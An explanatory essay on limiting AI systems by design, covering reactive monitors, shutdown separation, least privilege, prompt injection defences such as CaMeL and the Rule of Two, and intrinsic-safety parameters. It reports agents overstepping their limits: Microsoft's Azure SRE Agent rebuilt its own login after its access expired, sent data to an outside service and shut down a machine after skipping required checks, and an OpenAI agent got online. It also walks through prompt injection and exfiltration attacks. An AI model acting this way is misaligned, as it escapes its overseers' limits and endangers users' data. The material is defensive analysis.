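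Consider an AI driving a factory vehicle towards a wall. The vehicle is moving at speed v, the AI can accelerate it by at most a, and the simple controller can brake at b. If the monitor checks the vehicle every t seconds and the brakes respond immediately, it can leave the AI in control only while the distance to the wall is more than

vt + ½at² + (v + at)²/2b.

The first two terms give the distance the vehicle travels before the next check, assuming the AI accelerates as hard as it can. The last term is the braking distance from the speed reached by then. With v = 2 metres per second, a = 1 and b = 2 metres per second squared, the vehicle needs 1.3 metres to stop if checks come every tenth of a second and 4.8 metres if they come every second.

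This meets the definition of bounded by construction, since the calculation covers every command the AI could give. Its assumptions are about everything else, including the distance sensor, the monitor and the brakes. If a wet floor halved the braking force, the vehicle would need 2.4 metres to stop, and a monitor that intervened at 1.3 metres would be too late.

Schöning, Riechmann and Pfisterer (2022), in *AI for Closed-Loop Control Systems*, propose a design like this for industrial processes. They think the conventional controller is easy to add in principle, and that the hard part is setting when to switch between the two. The rule for the vehicle's safe distance can be written in one line, but a chemical reactor may have dozens of interacting temperatures, flows and pressures. The simple controller also needs a safe state it can reach, such as a stopped vehicle. An aircraft cannot stop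 in mid-air, and no controller can recall an email that someone has already read.

In Schöning and colleagues' other design, a conventional controller calculates each command and the AI may adjust it only within a fixed band, so no switching is needed. Engineers can also limit the AI's choice of set-points, the target values that a controller tries to maintain. For example, they might let the AI choose any temperature between 78 and 82 °C. Even if the AI always chose badly, the conventional controller would aim for a temperature that engineers had approved. The software that enforces the band is more like the barrier's resistor than a pressure switch, because it applies to every command and doesn't have to detect danger.

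But an AI can sometimes do harm with a series of values that are individually safe. Suppose it can move a pressure set-point by 0.2 bar either way in a process that oscillates easily. If it moves the set-point up and down at the process's natural frequency, the pressure swings grow. With a damping ratio of 0.05, which means that oscillations die away slowly, the pressure could eventually swing by about 2 bar either way. The designer therefore has to consider the worst sequence of adjustments, and may need to limit how quickly the AI can make them.

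### Keeping the AI out of the shutdown system

Many industrial plants have a safety instrumented system, a set of sensors, logic and valves used only to bring the plant to a safe state. Keeping an AI out of this system is simpler than building a monitor around the AI, and it lets engineers rely on conventional methods for the most important part.

The hydrogen forecasting system mentioned earlier, with its independent shutdown, is a recent example. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, October 2026) describes its design for ships that take on compressed hydrogen as fuel. When any of 29 sensors reads more than 0.9 per cent hydrogen, the system collects readings for 10 seconds and estimates the leak rate. It then forecasts how the gas will spread, including in places without sensors, and shows operators how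 certain the forecast is. The forecast takes seconds, whereas a conventional simulation would take hours.

If the hydrogen reaches 4 per cent, the lowest concentration that can burn, the shutdown system closes the valves and stops the pumps. A shutdown is costly and disruptive, so the forecast is useful if it helps operators deal with a leak earlier.

The forecast's average error was about 1.8 percentage points, nearly half the concentration at which hydrogen can burn. When the forecast is 3 per cent, the actual concentration could easily be 4 per cent or more. The forecast may be good enough for an early warning, but it would be a poor reason to cancel a shutdown. Flehmig and colleagues tested the system on experiments and simulations of a channel 5.8 metres long, not on a ship.

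Flehmig and colleagues classify their system using ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI in safety-related systems. Its six usage levels include A1, where AI makes automated decisions within a safety system, and D, where AI is outside the safety function and separate enough that it cannot affect that function. They place their forecaster at level D, where engineers can use existing methods to reduce risk and can even update the AI model during operation. For AI closer to the safety function, the technical report suggests a conventional backup, a restricted set of safe actions, or several models whose outputs the system compares.

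Level D is a reasonable classification, but it may understate the AI's influence. If reassuring forecasts persuade operators to wait, more leaks will reach 4 per cent and the shutdown system will have to act more often. Each time, the system could fail, even though the AI has no connection to it. The forecaster and the shutdown system also use the same hydrogen readings, so a faulty sensor could give both a false reading.

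The shutdown also has a let-through, which is the hydrogen that escapes before the leak stops. By the time the shutdown acts, the air around at least one sensor is already flammable. If the valves took five seconds to close, the largest leak in the tests would release another 6 grams of hydrogen, plus whatever was left in the pipe beyond the valves.

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) recommends a similar separation for computers that control physical equipment, such as dams and water treatment plants. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published the guidance with eight other agencies from the United States and six other countries. The agencies say large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in these systems. They also advise operators to keep a way to return to conventional automation or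 manual control, and to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved.

Human involvement is a procedural measure, the least desirable kind in the ranking that followed Kletz. CISA and its partners acknowledge part of the problem. They warn that trouble can escalate before operators notice it, and that people who rely on AI may forget how to run the equipment themselves. They suggest a partial answer, which is to use safety thresholds and readings from other sensors to prompt a person to intervene.

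Their advice on networks is closer to a passive limit. They prefer systems that send data out of the plant for the AI to analyse, without giving the AI a permanent route back in. If the hardware can carry data only out of the plant, the AI cannot send a command to a valve, however it behaves.

### The time from alarm to shutdown

Whether a reactive limit is fast enough depends on how quickly the harm develops.

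| Protection | What has to happen | Time needed | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier resistor | Nothing | None | Not relevant |
| Power-i, 100 m of cable | The supply detects the spark and switches off | 2.7 microseconds | About 5 microseconds |
| Power-i, 1,000 m of cable | The same | 13.9 microseconds | About 5 microseconds at full power |
| Hydrogen forecast | The system collects readings and makes a forecast, then an operator acts | More than 10 seconds | Perhaps a few minutes |

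With 1,000 metres of cable, Power-i misses the usual deadline, so the designer reduces the power. The operator of a hydrogen system may also miss the deadline, so the system has an independent shutdown.

It is much harder to set a deadline for a software agent. An agent can delete a database in less time than a person needs to read an alert, while a slow leak of confidential files might continue for weeks. Detection is also less certain. A spark always changes the current in a characteristic way, but a harmful action by an agent may look like ordinary work, and a capable agent might learn what the monitor looks for and avoid it.

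Detecting a problem does not guarantee a quick stop. During an OpenAI training run in September 2026, an alert came after about 12 minutes, but the run did not stop automatically as expected, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours later, according to the company's incident report as described in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026).

A company that plans to stop an agent within 20 minutes should therefore consider what happens if stopping it takes 162 minutes. The agent that can pay out $500 a minute could then lose $83,000 instead of the planned $12,000. To keep the loss to $12,000 even with that delay, the company would have to limit payments to about $62 a minute.

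## Limiting what a software agent is permitted to do

A company can give an agent fewer permissions so that it does less harm before someone stops it. An agent that can't issue refunds can't issue a wrong one, however long someone takes to read an alert. But the permissions that make an agent useful are often the ones an attacker would want, so the company can't remove them all.

### Why agents follow strangers' instructions

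Prompt injection works because the user's request and everything the agent reads reach the language model as a single sequence, as Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. Nobody knows a reliable way to make the model follow instructions in one part of the sequence and ignore them in another. Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack in which a website runs a visitor's text as a database command. Programmers largely solved that problem by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, but a language model has no separate input for data.

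An attacker can manipulate an agent by putting instructions in something it will read, without having access to the agent itself. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this indirect prompt injection. Attackers have already used prompt injection to get into private code repositories.

Developers can train a model to ignore injected instructions, or add a second model to detect them. Willison considers a detector that catches 99 per cent of attacks useless for security, because attackers will look for the other 1 per cent. If each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker who sends 300 different emails has a 95 per cent chance that at least one will work.

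### Least privilege and capabilities

Least privilege means giving a component only the authority its current task needs. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) gives the example of an agent summarising an email, which needs to read the message but not to send, forward or delete anything. If the agent can do those things while reading an attacker's message, the user's safety depends on the model refusing to follow the attacker's instructions. In 2026, an international group of researchers, companies and government institutes listed least privilege first among ten principles for managing AI agents.

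*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies the principle at five levels, from the list of tools to the authority that one agent passes to another. For an agent that handles complaints, a company could:

- show it the tools for complaints but not those for payroll
- allow a refund only at the step where the agent needs to make one
- limit the refund to the price the customer paid
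- remove card numbers from the records it reads
- prevent a second agent that drafts its replies from issuing refunds

Most operating systems make this difficult because they decide what a program may do by checking who is running it. A program that Alice runs can usually open any of Alice's files, even if it needs only one. This leads to the confused deputy problem, in which someone who lacks a permission tricks a program that has it into misusing it. Norman Hardy described the classic example in 1988. A compiler had permission to write to a system folder, where it kept usage statistics. A user told it to save output under the name of the billing file in the same folder, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

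An object capability avoids the problem by combining the name of a thing with the permission to use it, in a reference that a program cannot forge. A program starts with only the capabilities that someone gives it, and it cannot refer to anything else. Hardy's user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the user had no capability for the billing file. Anyone who holds a capability can pass on a weaker one. For example, a company could write a small program that pays one supplier up to $500 a month, and give the agent a capability for that program but not for the bank account.

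Iyer and Babu call language-model agents confused deputies "by construction", because the agents use their own authority to carry out instructions that may have come from someone else.

### Asking an agent to use less authority

Giving an agent broad permissions is simpler than restricting them, but it relies on the agent to use the weakest tool that works. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested eleven models and found that most of them sometimes chose a more powerful tool than they needed, especially after another tool had failed. Three did so in less than 10 per cent of cases.

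In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran the test's 544 scenarios on eight models. In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager. It can use any of three ordinary personnel tools or three powerful ones, such as a tool that writes directly to the database and skips the usual checks. Each ordinary tool returns a temporary error the first time and works the second, so the agent never needs a powerful one.

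Parkinson and colleagues labelled each tool with how much authority it carried. The labels reduced premature use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, but on most models they mainly delayed the use of these tools until each ordinary tool had failed once. Labels worked better with an instruction to use the least authority possible. In the most successful case, the two together raised the share of tasks completed without a powerful tool from 18.8 to 51.1 per cent. In the remaining 48.9 per cent, the agent used a powerful tool or didn't finish.

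Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that training cannot make an agent's actions safe. A model can learn from examples to refuse to write a threatening message, because the message is harmful whoever asked for it. But deleting a user's account is harmful only if no authorized person asked for it, and the command is the same either way. Li and Zhao conclude that training can teach a model only which words tend to accompany attacks.

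In one case, a developer had trained a model to reject injected instructions, and it rejected more than 90 per cent of attacks on a standard benchmark. But it obeyed 78 per cent of the time when attackers disguised their requests, for example by describing the deletion of an account as part of a quality test. The original model had refused to delete the account. Models with this kind of training also failed at the first step of 47 to 77 per cent of harmless tasks, compared with 3 per cent for the original model.

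Li and Zhao also offer a plausible explanation for why agents prefer powerful tools even when no attacker is involved. A tool that searches one folder needs the folder's name, while a tool that searches the whole account may need no input, so the more powerful tool is easier to use.

This evidence shows that some training methods backfire, but others may not. A developer can tell the model what the user has authorised, and Parkinson and colleagues' labels helped by supplying some of this information. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) proposes training agents with a penalty for using more authority than a task needs, which may well work better than training them to refuse. But the powerful tool is still available and training changes only how often the agent uses it, so a designer who wants a bound has to assume that the agent will use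 every tool it has.

### Withholding a tool until it is needed

Iyer and Babu's system, Risk-Aware Causal Gating, hides risky tools until the agent needs them and has permission to use them. Software outside the model keeps the list of available tools and blocks any call to a tool that isn't on it, even if the call gives the tool's correct name.

Each tool has a description of what it requires, what it produces and how risky it is. A risky tool also requires an authorisation, such as a record that the user has confirmed the recipient of an email. Only trusted steps can create this record, so a message containing the words "the recipient is confirmed" does not count as authorisation.

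The system also favours routes to the goal that avoid risky tools. It counts one point for each step, adds λ points for a moderately risky tool and 4λ for a very risky one, and picks the route with the lowest total. At the default λ = 2, using one very risky tool adds 8 points, so the system would choose a safe route even if it took seven more steps.

On a benchmark that Iyer and Babu built, the system never made a risky tool available without authorisation. Injected text therefore never caused the high-risk action it was written to cause, and the agent could still complete tasks that needed risky tools. Tests with seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon showed the same pattern. The protection failed when the researchers let injected text create the authorisation.

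Once the agent has a tool, the system does not check how the agent uses it. If a user approves an email to a colleague, the email-sending tool becomes available, and the agent might then send the message to someone else. To prevent this, a designer has to control the details of each action as well as the choice of tool.

### How CaMeL handles an invoice

CaMeL does both. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published it in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It builds on Willison's 2023 design, in which one model plans and another reads.

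Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the builder's latest invoice. An attacker has got into the builder's email account and sent a false invoice with a new bank account number. The email also contains hidden instructions for the agent to forward the user's inbox to the attacker. CaMeL would handle the request as follows.

1. The planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the builder's latest email, extracts the amount and the account number, and makes the payment.
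2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, starts running the program and fetches the email. The planning model never sees the text.
3. A second model, called the quarantined model, reads the email and returns an amount and an account number. It cannot use any tools.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. Both values came from an email, so it marks them as untrusted.
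5. Before making the payment, the interpreter checks it against a policy. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give an example of a policy that forbids sending money if the recipient or the amount depends on untrusted data. The interpreter therefore blocks the payment or asks the user to approve it.

The hidden instruction does nothing, because the plan has no step for forwarding email and the quarantined model can't add one. The false account number is more dangerous. Willison's original design would have sent the money to the attacker, since the plan was correct and only the account number was wrong. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out this weakness and added the records and policies to address it. They call the records capabilities, although they are labels on data, not the kind of references Hardy's compiler would have needed.

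This policy would also block a genuine invoice. A more practical policy might require the account number to come from the user's saved payees, but accept an amount of up to $500 from an email. The agent could then pay most of the builder's invoices without asking. A false invoice could still make the user overpay the builder by up to $500, but the money would not go to the attacker's account.

### What CaMeL guarantees and what it leaves open

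The guarantee is that text from outside cannot add a step to the plan and that no action that breaks a policy can go ahead. It depends on the interpreter and tools working correctly, the data labels being right, and the user's request and the planning model being trustworthy.

The guarantee doesn't cover whether the agent's answers are true. If the user asks for a summary of an email, an attacker can make the quarantined model write a false one. The agent uses no forbidden tool, but the user may still act on the summary. Kim and colleagues also describe attacks that contain no instructions, only false data such as a wrong figure for a payment.

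Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. A policy that trusts every address in the user's contacts is only as secure as the rule for adding contacts. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, still finds such policies difficult to think through.

The interpreter may have flaws too. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found that CaMeL marks a value as secret when a step that depends on a secret changes it, but not when the secret causes the program to skip the change. An attacker could use this to learn whether someone's bank balance is above a certain amount. They also found that CaMeL treated an untrusted value as trusted once it was inserted into a longer piece of text. They wrote a new programming language for agents and gave a computer-checked proof that its interpreter does not have this kind of flaw.

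A more basic limitation is that CaMeL trusts the planning model. In Nikolaou and colleagues' version, any value the planning model writes directly into the program counts as trusted. If the model made up an account number, the payment would satisfy their policy. CaMeL therefore limits what an outside attacker can do through the quarantined model, but it isn't fully bounded by construction, because that definition covers every behaviour of the AI. The list of saved payees and the $500 limit come closer, because they apply whichever model chooses the account and the amount.

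Nikolaou and colleagues also check the whole plan before it runs. For example, a security team might require approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when it reached that step, perhaps after a long investigation. The earlier check finds the problem at the start and sends the plan back to the planning model for correction. Because it allows for any number of loop repetitions, including numbers that could never occur, it may reject safe plans.

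When several agents work together, one agent's message can become another's instructions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends the interpreter across agents so that untrusted data in a message cannot enter the next agent's instructions.

### How many tasks the agents still complete

Researchers often test these defences on *AgentDojo*, a benchmark with 97 tasks, such as managing email and making bank payments, and 629 security tests. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks with two models, three times per task. Both models completed 37.5 per cent of the tasks with the policy checks on, and 67 and 71 per cent with them off. CaMeL still keeps planning and reading separate when the checks are off, so the higher scores are not those of an undefended agent.

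Other systems have had similar losses. TypeGuard, which Garby and colleagues use for comparison, checks an agent's programs with the type system of the programming language Haskell. *SPA* (2026) describes an agent that plans before it reads and keeps its results for later requests. The table shows tasks completed when there was no attack.

| System | Tasks | Completed, checks off | Completed, checks on | Successful attacks, checks on |
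|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CaMeL | Banking | 67–71% | 37.5% | 0 of 588 |
| TypeGuard | Slack messaging | 71% | 38% | 0 of 105 |
| *SPA* | Single requests | 53% | 29% | 0.0% |
| Randori | Banking | – | 65–75% | 2 of 1,296 |

Without CaMeL's checks, only 5 of the benchmark's 622 attacks on the banking agent succeeded, so the checks stopped very few attacks and prevented nearly half of the useful work. But the benchmark may understate the checks' value, because its attacks weren't written to defeat this particular agent. A determined attacker would look for the few kinds of attack that work and repeat them. Garby and colleagues calculate that even a perfect score, resisting all 141 runs of the more difficult attacks, shows only that the true rate of resistance is probably above 92 per cent, because the runs repeat just 47 combinations of task and attack.

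Garby and colleagues' own agent, Randori, seems to avoid most of the loss. Before running its program on real data, it tests the program in a simulated world, where it can correct mistakes without reading anything untrusted. The planning model can also approve a particular use of untrusted data in advance, for example by allowing the amount in a named file to go into a payment. These approvals relax the limit, and without them the share of tasks completed fell from 75 to 62.5 per cent with one model and from 65 to 54 per cent with another.

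Both successful attacks on Randori exploited such an approval. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Tracking where data came from can't help when the user has asked the agent to follow instructions in that data. CaMeL's developers found the same case in their own tests and excluded it from the attacks they aim to prevent.

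A similar task exposed a weakness in CaMeL when its checks were turned off. The user asked the agent to follow a file's instructions exactly, and the planning model wrote a program with a branch for every tool. Whoever wrote the file could then choose which tools the agent used. Separating planning from reading is meant to prevent this.

### Restricting an agent at Microsoft

Companies also have to limit agents that go wrong without an attacker. In *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026), the Microsoft engineers Mehta and Agarwal describe four incidents with Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems.

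- **Credentials:** When the agent's temporary access to GitHub expired, it read the source code of the software that controlled it and rebuilt the login procedure. It then asked a researcher to complete the login, and saved the new credentials for later use.
- **Data:** The agent had to interpret a screenshot but had no tool for reading images. It found a free text-recognition service on the Internet and sent the image there.
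- **Secrets:** The agent found a customer's credential during an investigation. It then copied the credential into its report and into its long-term memory, where it added a reminder that the credential was off limits.
- **Shutdown:** Engineers had told the agent to complete five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine. The logging service failed after the third check, but the agent remembered a similar case that had been safe and shut the machine down anyway.

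Microsoft originally ran the agent's programs and the software that controlled them on the same machine. It then moved the programs to a separate virtual machine that blocks outgoing connections by default. The agent can still try to send a screenshot to a stranger's website, but the connection fails.

The agent also no longer holds real credentials. When one of its programs needs to log in, it receives a token that is useless by itself. A proxy outside the virtual machine replaces the token with a real credential only once, and only for one destination and one operation. This arrangement is close to an object capability. The proxy doesn't stop the agent from finding secrets in a customer's files, so Microsoft is also testing software that removes those secrets before the model reads the text.

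None of this would have prevented the shutdown, because the agent was allowed to shut down machines. The agent can now read without asking, but a person must approve every change, and deletions are blocked. Microsoft is building a separate guard that will assess the risk of each change from the operation, its target and the evidence for it, and let low-risk changes go ahead without approval. This should save time, but it replaces a firm limit with a judgment that could be wrong.

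Several people share the agent, so it could also become a "confused deputy", using its own permissions to do something for a colleague that the colleague isn't allowed to do. Microsoft therefore limits each session to the permissions of the person who started it, including which tools and memories the agent can use.

Microsoft gives no figures for how much safer the agent has become, and it is still finding gaps. In one case, the agent could carry out a blocked action through a different tool. In another, an external tool provider could expand what its tools did after Microsoft had approved them.

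### Whether a restricted agent is still useful

For software agents, the weakest premise of the argument for bounding AI systems is the fifth, that the systems remain useful under the limit, because people want agents for work whose steps they can't specify in advance. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* suggests that this tempts developers to grant a wide range of tools and credentials from the start.

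Users are similarly tempted to grant too much access, because a missing permission stops the work until someone grants it, while an unnecessary one usually causes no trouble for months. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026), a study of a popular open-source agent and others like it, lists default settings that allow too much access to files or tools among the common weaknesses. The study does not measure how often users grant more access than they need, so this part of the objection rests more on incentives than on data.

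The lost work is easier to estimate. CaMeL's policy checks left about 31 more of every 100 banking tasks unfinished. If a person paid $60 an hour needs five minutes to do each one, the checks cost about $156 per 100 tasks. They would be worth having if they prevented at least one $10,000 theft in about every 6,400 tasks. A business that receives invoices from strangers might well accept that cost, but someone who only wants help sorting receipts probably wouldn't.

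Defences like CaMeL have reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30 per cent compared with agents that could do anything without asking. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that this comparison is unfair, because in practice many agents without these defences have to ask a person before any important action. An agent with reliable labels needs to ask only when an action would break a policy.

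Kolluri and colleagues therefore counted how often a person would have to step in. On AgentDojo, tracking where data came from reduced these interruptions by a factor of up to 1.5 without lowering the number of tasks completed. Their agent, Prudentia, can take the policies into account when it plans. It reduced interruptions by a factor of up to 1.9, and it completed up to 9 per cent more tasks without human help than an earlier agent with the same kind of defence.

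Prudentia can also ask the user to approve data instead of actions. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving each job. This saves nine interruptions, but if an attacker has hidden an eleventh job in the email and the user doesn't notice, the agent will treat that one as trustworthy too.

Asking for approval less often may also make the remaining requests more effective. Willison warns that people who are constantly asked for approval start agreeing to everything. He mentions the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a fraudulent email while jet-lagged.

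Another option is to grant narrow permissions for each task and remove them afterwards, as Microsoft does. It is hard to work out which permissions a task needs. One method derives them from the wording of the user's request, but *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that requests can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated request may ask for more than the user intended. It recommends judging such systems by how many attacks they stop, how often they refuse legitimate actions, and how much work they create for users.

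Making actions reversible lets a company grant broader permissions with less risk. *Parallax* describes an agent system that saves the affected files or data before any destructive action, so people can restore them if the system's other checks fail. In tests with 280 attacks, the default checks let about 1 per cent through. An agent with this protection could safely have permission to tidy a folder, provided it can't delete the saved copies.

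A company can also divide the work into stages. An agent might investigate a fault at three in the morning and prepare a repair, then wait for an engineer to approve it. This keeps much of the benefit of using an agent if the investigation takes an hour and the approval takes a minute, but it helps less if the service stays down until the engineer wakes up.

These replies work best when the user's request determines the steps. No task in WASP, another benchmark, required the agent to decide what to do from untrusted data, and Prudentia completed its work there without any approvals. When the user wants the agent to do whatever an incoming document says, the company has to let the document's author direct the agent or have a person check the document. The company can then limit the harm only by restricting the agent's actions, for example by capping each payment, but even narrow permissions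 can be harmful in combination.

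## Whether safe parts make a safe whole

A refinery may buy its barriers from one company, its pressure sensors from another and its cable from a third. Each part can meet the intrinsic safety standard, but the refinery's operators also need to know that the parts are safe once connected. The third premise of the argument for bounding AI systems is likewise that limits on the parts add up to a limit on the whole. Electrical engineers check the connected parts with simple arithmetic, which has turned out to allow slightly more than is safe.

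### Checking a connection with arithmetic

Manufacturers publish each device's electrical limits, called entity parameters. Pepperl+Fuchs' *Ensuring Product Safety in Hazardous Areas with Intrinsic Safety* (2024) explains how to compare the parameters of a source, such as a barrier, with those of a field device, such as a sensor.

| Quantity | Source | Field device | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
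| Voltage | Uo, the most it can supply | Ui, the most it tolerates | Uo ≤ Ui |
| Current | Io, the most it can supply | Ii, the most it tolerates | Io ≤ Ii |
| Power | Po, the most it can supply | Pi, the most it tolerates | Po ≤ Pi |
| Capacitance | Co, the most anyone may connect | Ci, the amount at its terminals | Ci + Ccable ≤ Co |
| Inductance | Lo, the most anyone may connect | Li, the amount at its terminals | Li + Lcable ≤ Lo |

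IECEx's *Document for discussion at the 2018 ExTAG Cannes meeting* (2018), from the international certification system for such equipment, gives the values for a real source. The source supplies at most 25.2 volts, 93 milliamperes and 0.586 watts, and for hydrogen it permits up to 107 nanofarads and 4.11 millihenries to be connected. Suppose a plant wants to connect a sensor that tolerates 30 volts, 100 milliamperes and 0.8 watts, and has 5 nanofarads and 0.02 millihenries at its terminals. The cable is 300 metres long, with 200 picofarads and 1 microhenry per metre.

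The voltage, current and power all pass. The total capacitance is 5 + 60 = 65 nanofarads and the total inductance is 0.02 + 0.3 = 0.32 millihenries, so these pass too. The cable could be up to 510 metres long before its capacitance became too high. None of these checks requires knowing what is inside either device.

The arithmetic needs a correction when a circuit has both capacitance and inductance, because the energy stored in one can reinforce the supply to the other. Under the 2011 edition of the standard, which the IECEx document quotes, the full permitted amounts applied if either the device's capacitance or its inductance was below 1 per cent of its permitted amount. If both were higher, the user had to halve both amounts. The cable did not count towards the 1 per cent, presumably because its stored energy is spread along its length.

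The sensor's inductance is 0.5 per cent of the permitted amount, so the full values apply. If its inductance were 0.1 millihenries, its inductance and capacitance would both exceed 1 per cent of the permitted amounts, so the permitted capacitance would fall to 53.5 nanofarads and the same 300-metre cable would be too long.

### Two permitted values that reinforce each other

The halving rule does not cover capacitance combined with current from the source. The table of permitted capacitance came from experiments in which a resistor of several thousand ohms separated the capacitor from the supply, but real barriers often have a few hundred ohms or less.

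*Short study on simple capacitive circuits with low decoupling resistance* (2018), from the German metrology institute PTB, tested whether this mattered. The apparatus dragged tungsten wires across a cadmium disc in a hydrogen mixture, repeatedly making and breaking the circuit. One test used 20 volts and 900 nanofarads, the limit in the table before any safety factor. With a 10,000-ohm resistor, the probability of ignition was about 0.0027 per contact. PTB then used a 43-ohm resistor, which let the source also deliver about 464 milliamperes, the limit in the standard's separate table for current, and the probability rose to 0.061.

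The extra current added little to each spark, because the capacitor was already discharging several amperes. Its main effect was to recharge the capacitor faster. Recharging time is proportional to resistance times capacitance, and that product fell from 9 milliseconds to 39 microseconds. The capacitor could now recharge while a wire was still moving across the disc, so one contact could produce many full-strength sparks. If each spark had the original 0.0027 chance of igniting the gas, 23 sparks per contact would account for the increase.

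PTB found the same effect with three other capacitors. It then lowered the voltage until ignition took roughly 1,000 contacts, the level of risk the standard's limits are based on.

| Capacitance | Original voltage | Contacts per ignition, large resistor | Contacts per ignition, small resistor | Reduced voltage | Contacts per ignition at reduced voltage |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 94 nF | 40 V | 440 | 17 | 36 V | 1,389 |
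| 272 nF | 28 V | 1,639 | 26 | 25 V | 1,007 |
| 900 nF | 20 V | 370 | 16 | 17.2 V | 1,274 |
| 3,000 nF | 15 V | 2,890 | 189 | 14 V | 1,493 |

The 900-nanofarad circuit needed a 14 per cent cut in voltage, to 17.2 volts, to pass. TestSafe, an Australian laboratory, pointed out that the tables would have allowed 770 milliamperes and 1,660 nanofarads at that voltage. The circuit that passed had 400 milliamperes and 900 nanofarads, so at 17.2 volts a designer could use only about half of each permitted value.

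PTB proposed leaving existing equipment alone, because the usual safety factor of 1.5 was enough to absorb the effect and PTB knew of no fatal accidents. TestSafe estimated that the real safety factor was about 1.3 or less. That estimate is consistent with PTB's tests, which reduced the voltage by a factor of at most 1.16, since 1.5 divided by 1.16 is about 1.3. PTB and TestSafe differ over how much of the safety margin an interaction may use up.

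TestSafe had also tested the certified source described above with 4.15 microfarads, the capacitance its certificate permitted in mines, and the gas exploded. The test gas ignites more easily than methane, to represent the safety factor, so the explosion suggests that the margin was too small, not that the circuit would ignite methane in a mine. In IECEx's *Spark Assessment involving a combination of resistive and capacitive parameters* (2019), TestSafe proposed halving the permitted current and capacitance when they occur together.

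The committee that maintains the standard disagreed and decided that the next edition would let designers use the two tables independently, according to IECEx's *Compilation of comments and observations on ExTAG/522B/CD* (2019). The 2011 edition had warned that connecting a capacitor to a source with little margin could make the circuit unsafe. The 2023 edition, as reproduced by the Bureau of Indian Standards, says that designers need not consider the source's contribution, because the source is already intrinsically safe and the capacitance data include large safety factors. The new edition keeps the 1 per cent and halving rules for capacitance combined with inductance, and applies them inside equipment as well as at its terminals.

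This is probably reasonable for the circuits PTB tested, but PTB did not study other gas groups or cables. Any margin the interaction uses up cannot also cover other errors.

The 2023 edition also offers an optional chart for checking voltage, current, capacitance and inductance together. In July 2026, the IEC gave an example with a source of 19 volts and 200 milliamperes and an inductance of 0.15 millihenries. For this circuit, the chart allows 150 nanofarads of capacitance, while the table based on voltage alone allows 258. A joint limit is more reliable than separate ones, but whoever draws the chart must first know which quantities interact.

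### The lethal trifecta

Permissions that are acceptable separately can be dangerous when a software agent has them together. In June 2025, Willison named one such combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send information out. An attacker can use prompt injection to make an agent with all three find the data and send it.

A month earlier, the security company Invariant Labs had demonstrated this with a tool that connects agents to GitHub, where programmers store code. An attacker posted a message containing instructions in a public project. When the owner asked an agent to look at the project's messages, the agent followed the instructions, collected information from the owner's private projects and published it in the public one. Reading messages, reading private projects and publishing changes are all ordinary parts of a programmer's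 work.

An agent's ability to send data out is easy to overlook. An agent without email might still display an image in its answer, and the image's web address could contain the stolen data. The user's browser would send that address to the attacker's server when it loaded the image.

### Meta's Rule of Two

In October 2025, Meta published the Agents Rule of Two, which turns the trifecta into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

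- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it can change things or communicate with the outside world

If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to approve the agent's actions. As with entity parameters, the designer can apply the rule using a few facts about each agent, without examining how the model works.

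The three permitted pairs do not give equal protection against data theft. An agent without B has no private data to leak, and an agent without C cannot send any out. If the enforcement layer holds, these limits can bound the harm whatever the model does. An agent without A is safe from injected instructions, but it can still leak data by mistake, so its protection depends on the model's behaviour. Microsoft's agent, for example, sent a screenshot to a stranger's website without any attacker telling it to.

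Willison welcomed the rule but objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled all three pairs "safe", because an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do damage even if it has no private data. Meta replied that B covers any sensitive system, so an agent without B should be able to change only things that matter little, and it replaced "safe" with "lower risk". This answers the objection but leaves the designer to decide what is sensitive. A company's public social media account holds no secrets, yet an attacker who made an agent post insults there could do considerable harm.

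The rule is also hard to follow for some of the most popular uses of agents. An email assistant reads messages from strangers, has access to private correspondence and sends replies, so it has all three properties. Meta falls back on human approval in such cases, but acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning without reading it.

### Agents that pass messages to each other

A group of agents can break the Rule of Two even if each member obeys it. Suppose one agent reads job applications and posts summaries in a company's internal chat, which gives it A and C. A second agent reads the chat, has access to salary records and can send email. Its designer regards the chat as trustworthy, so the agent seems to have only B and C. An applicant could hide instructions in a CV telling the second agent to email the salaries, and the first agent could repeat those instructions in its summary.

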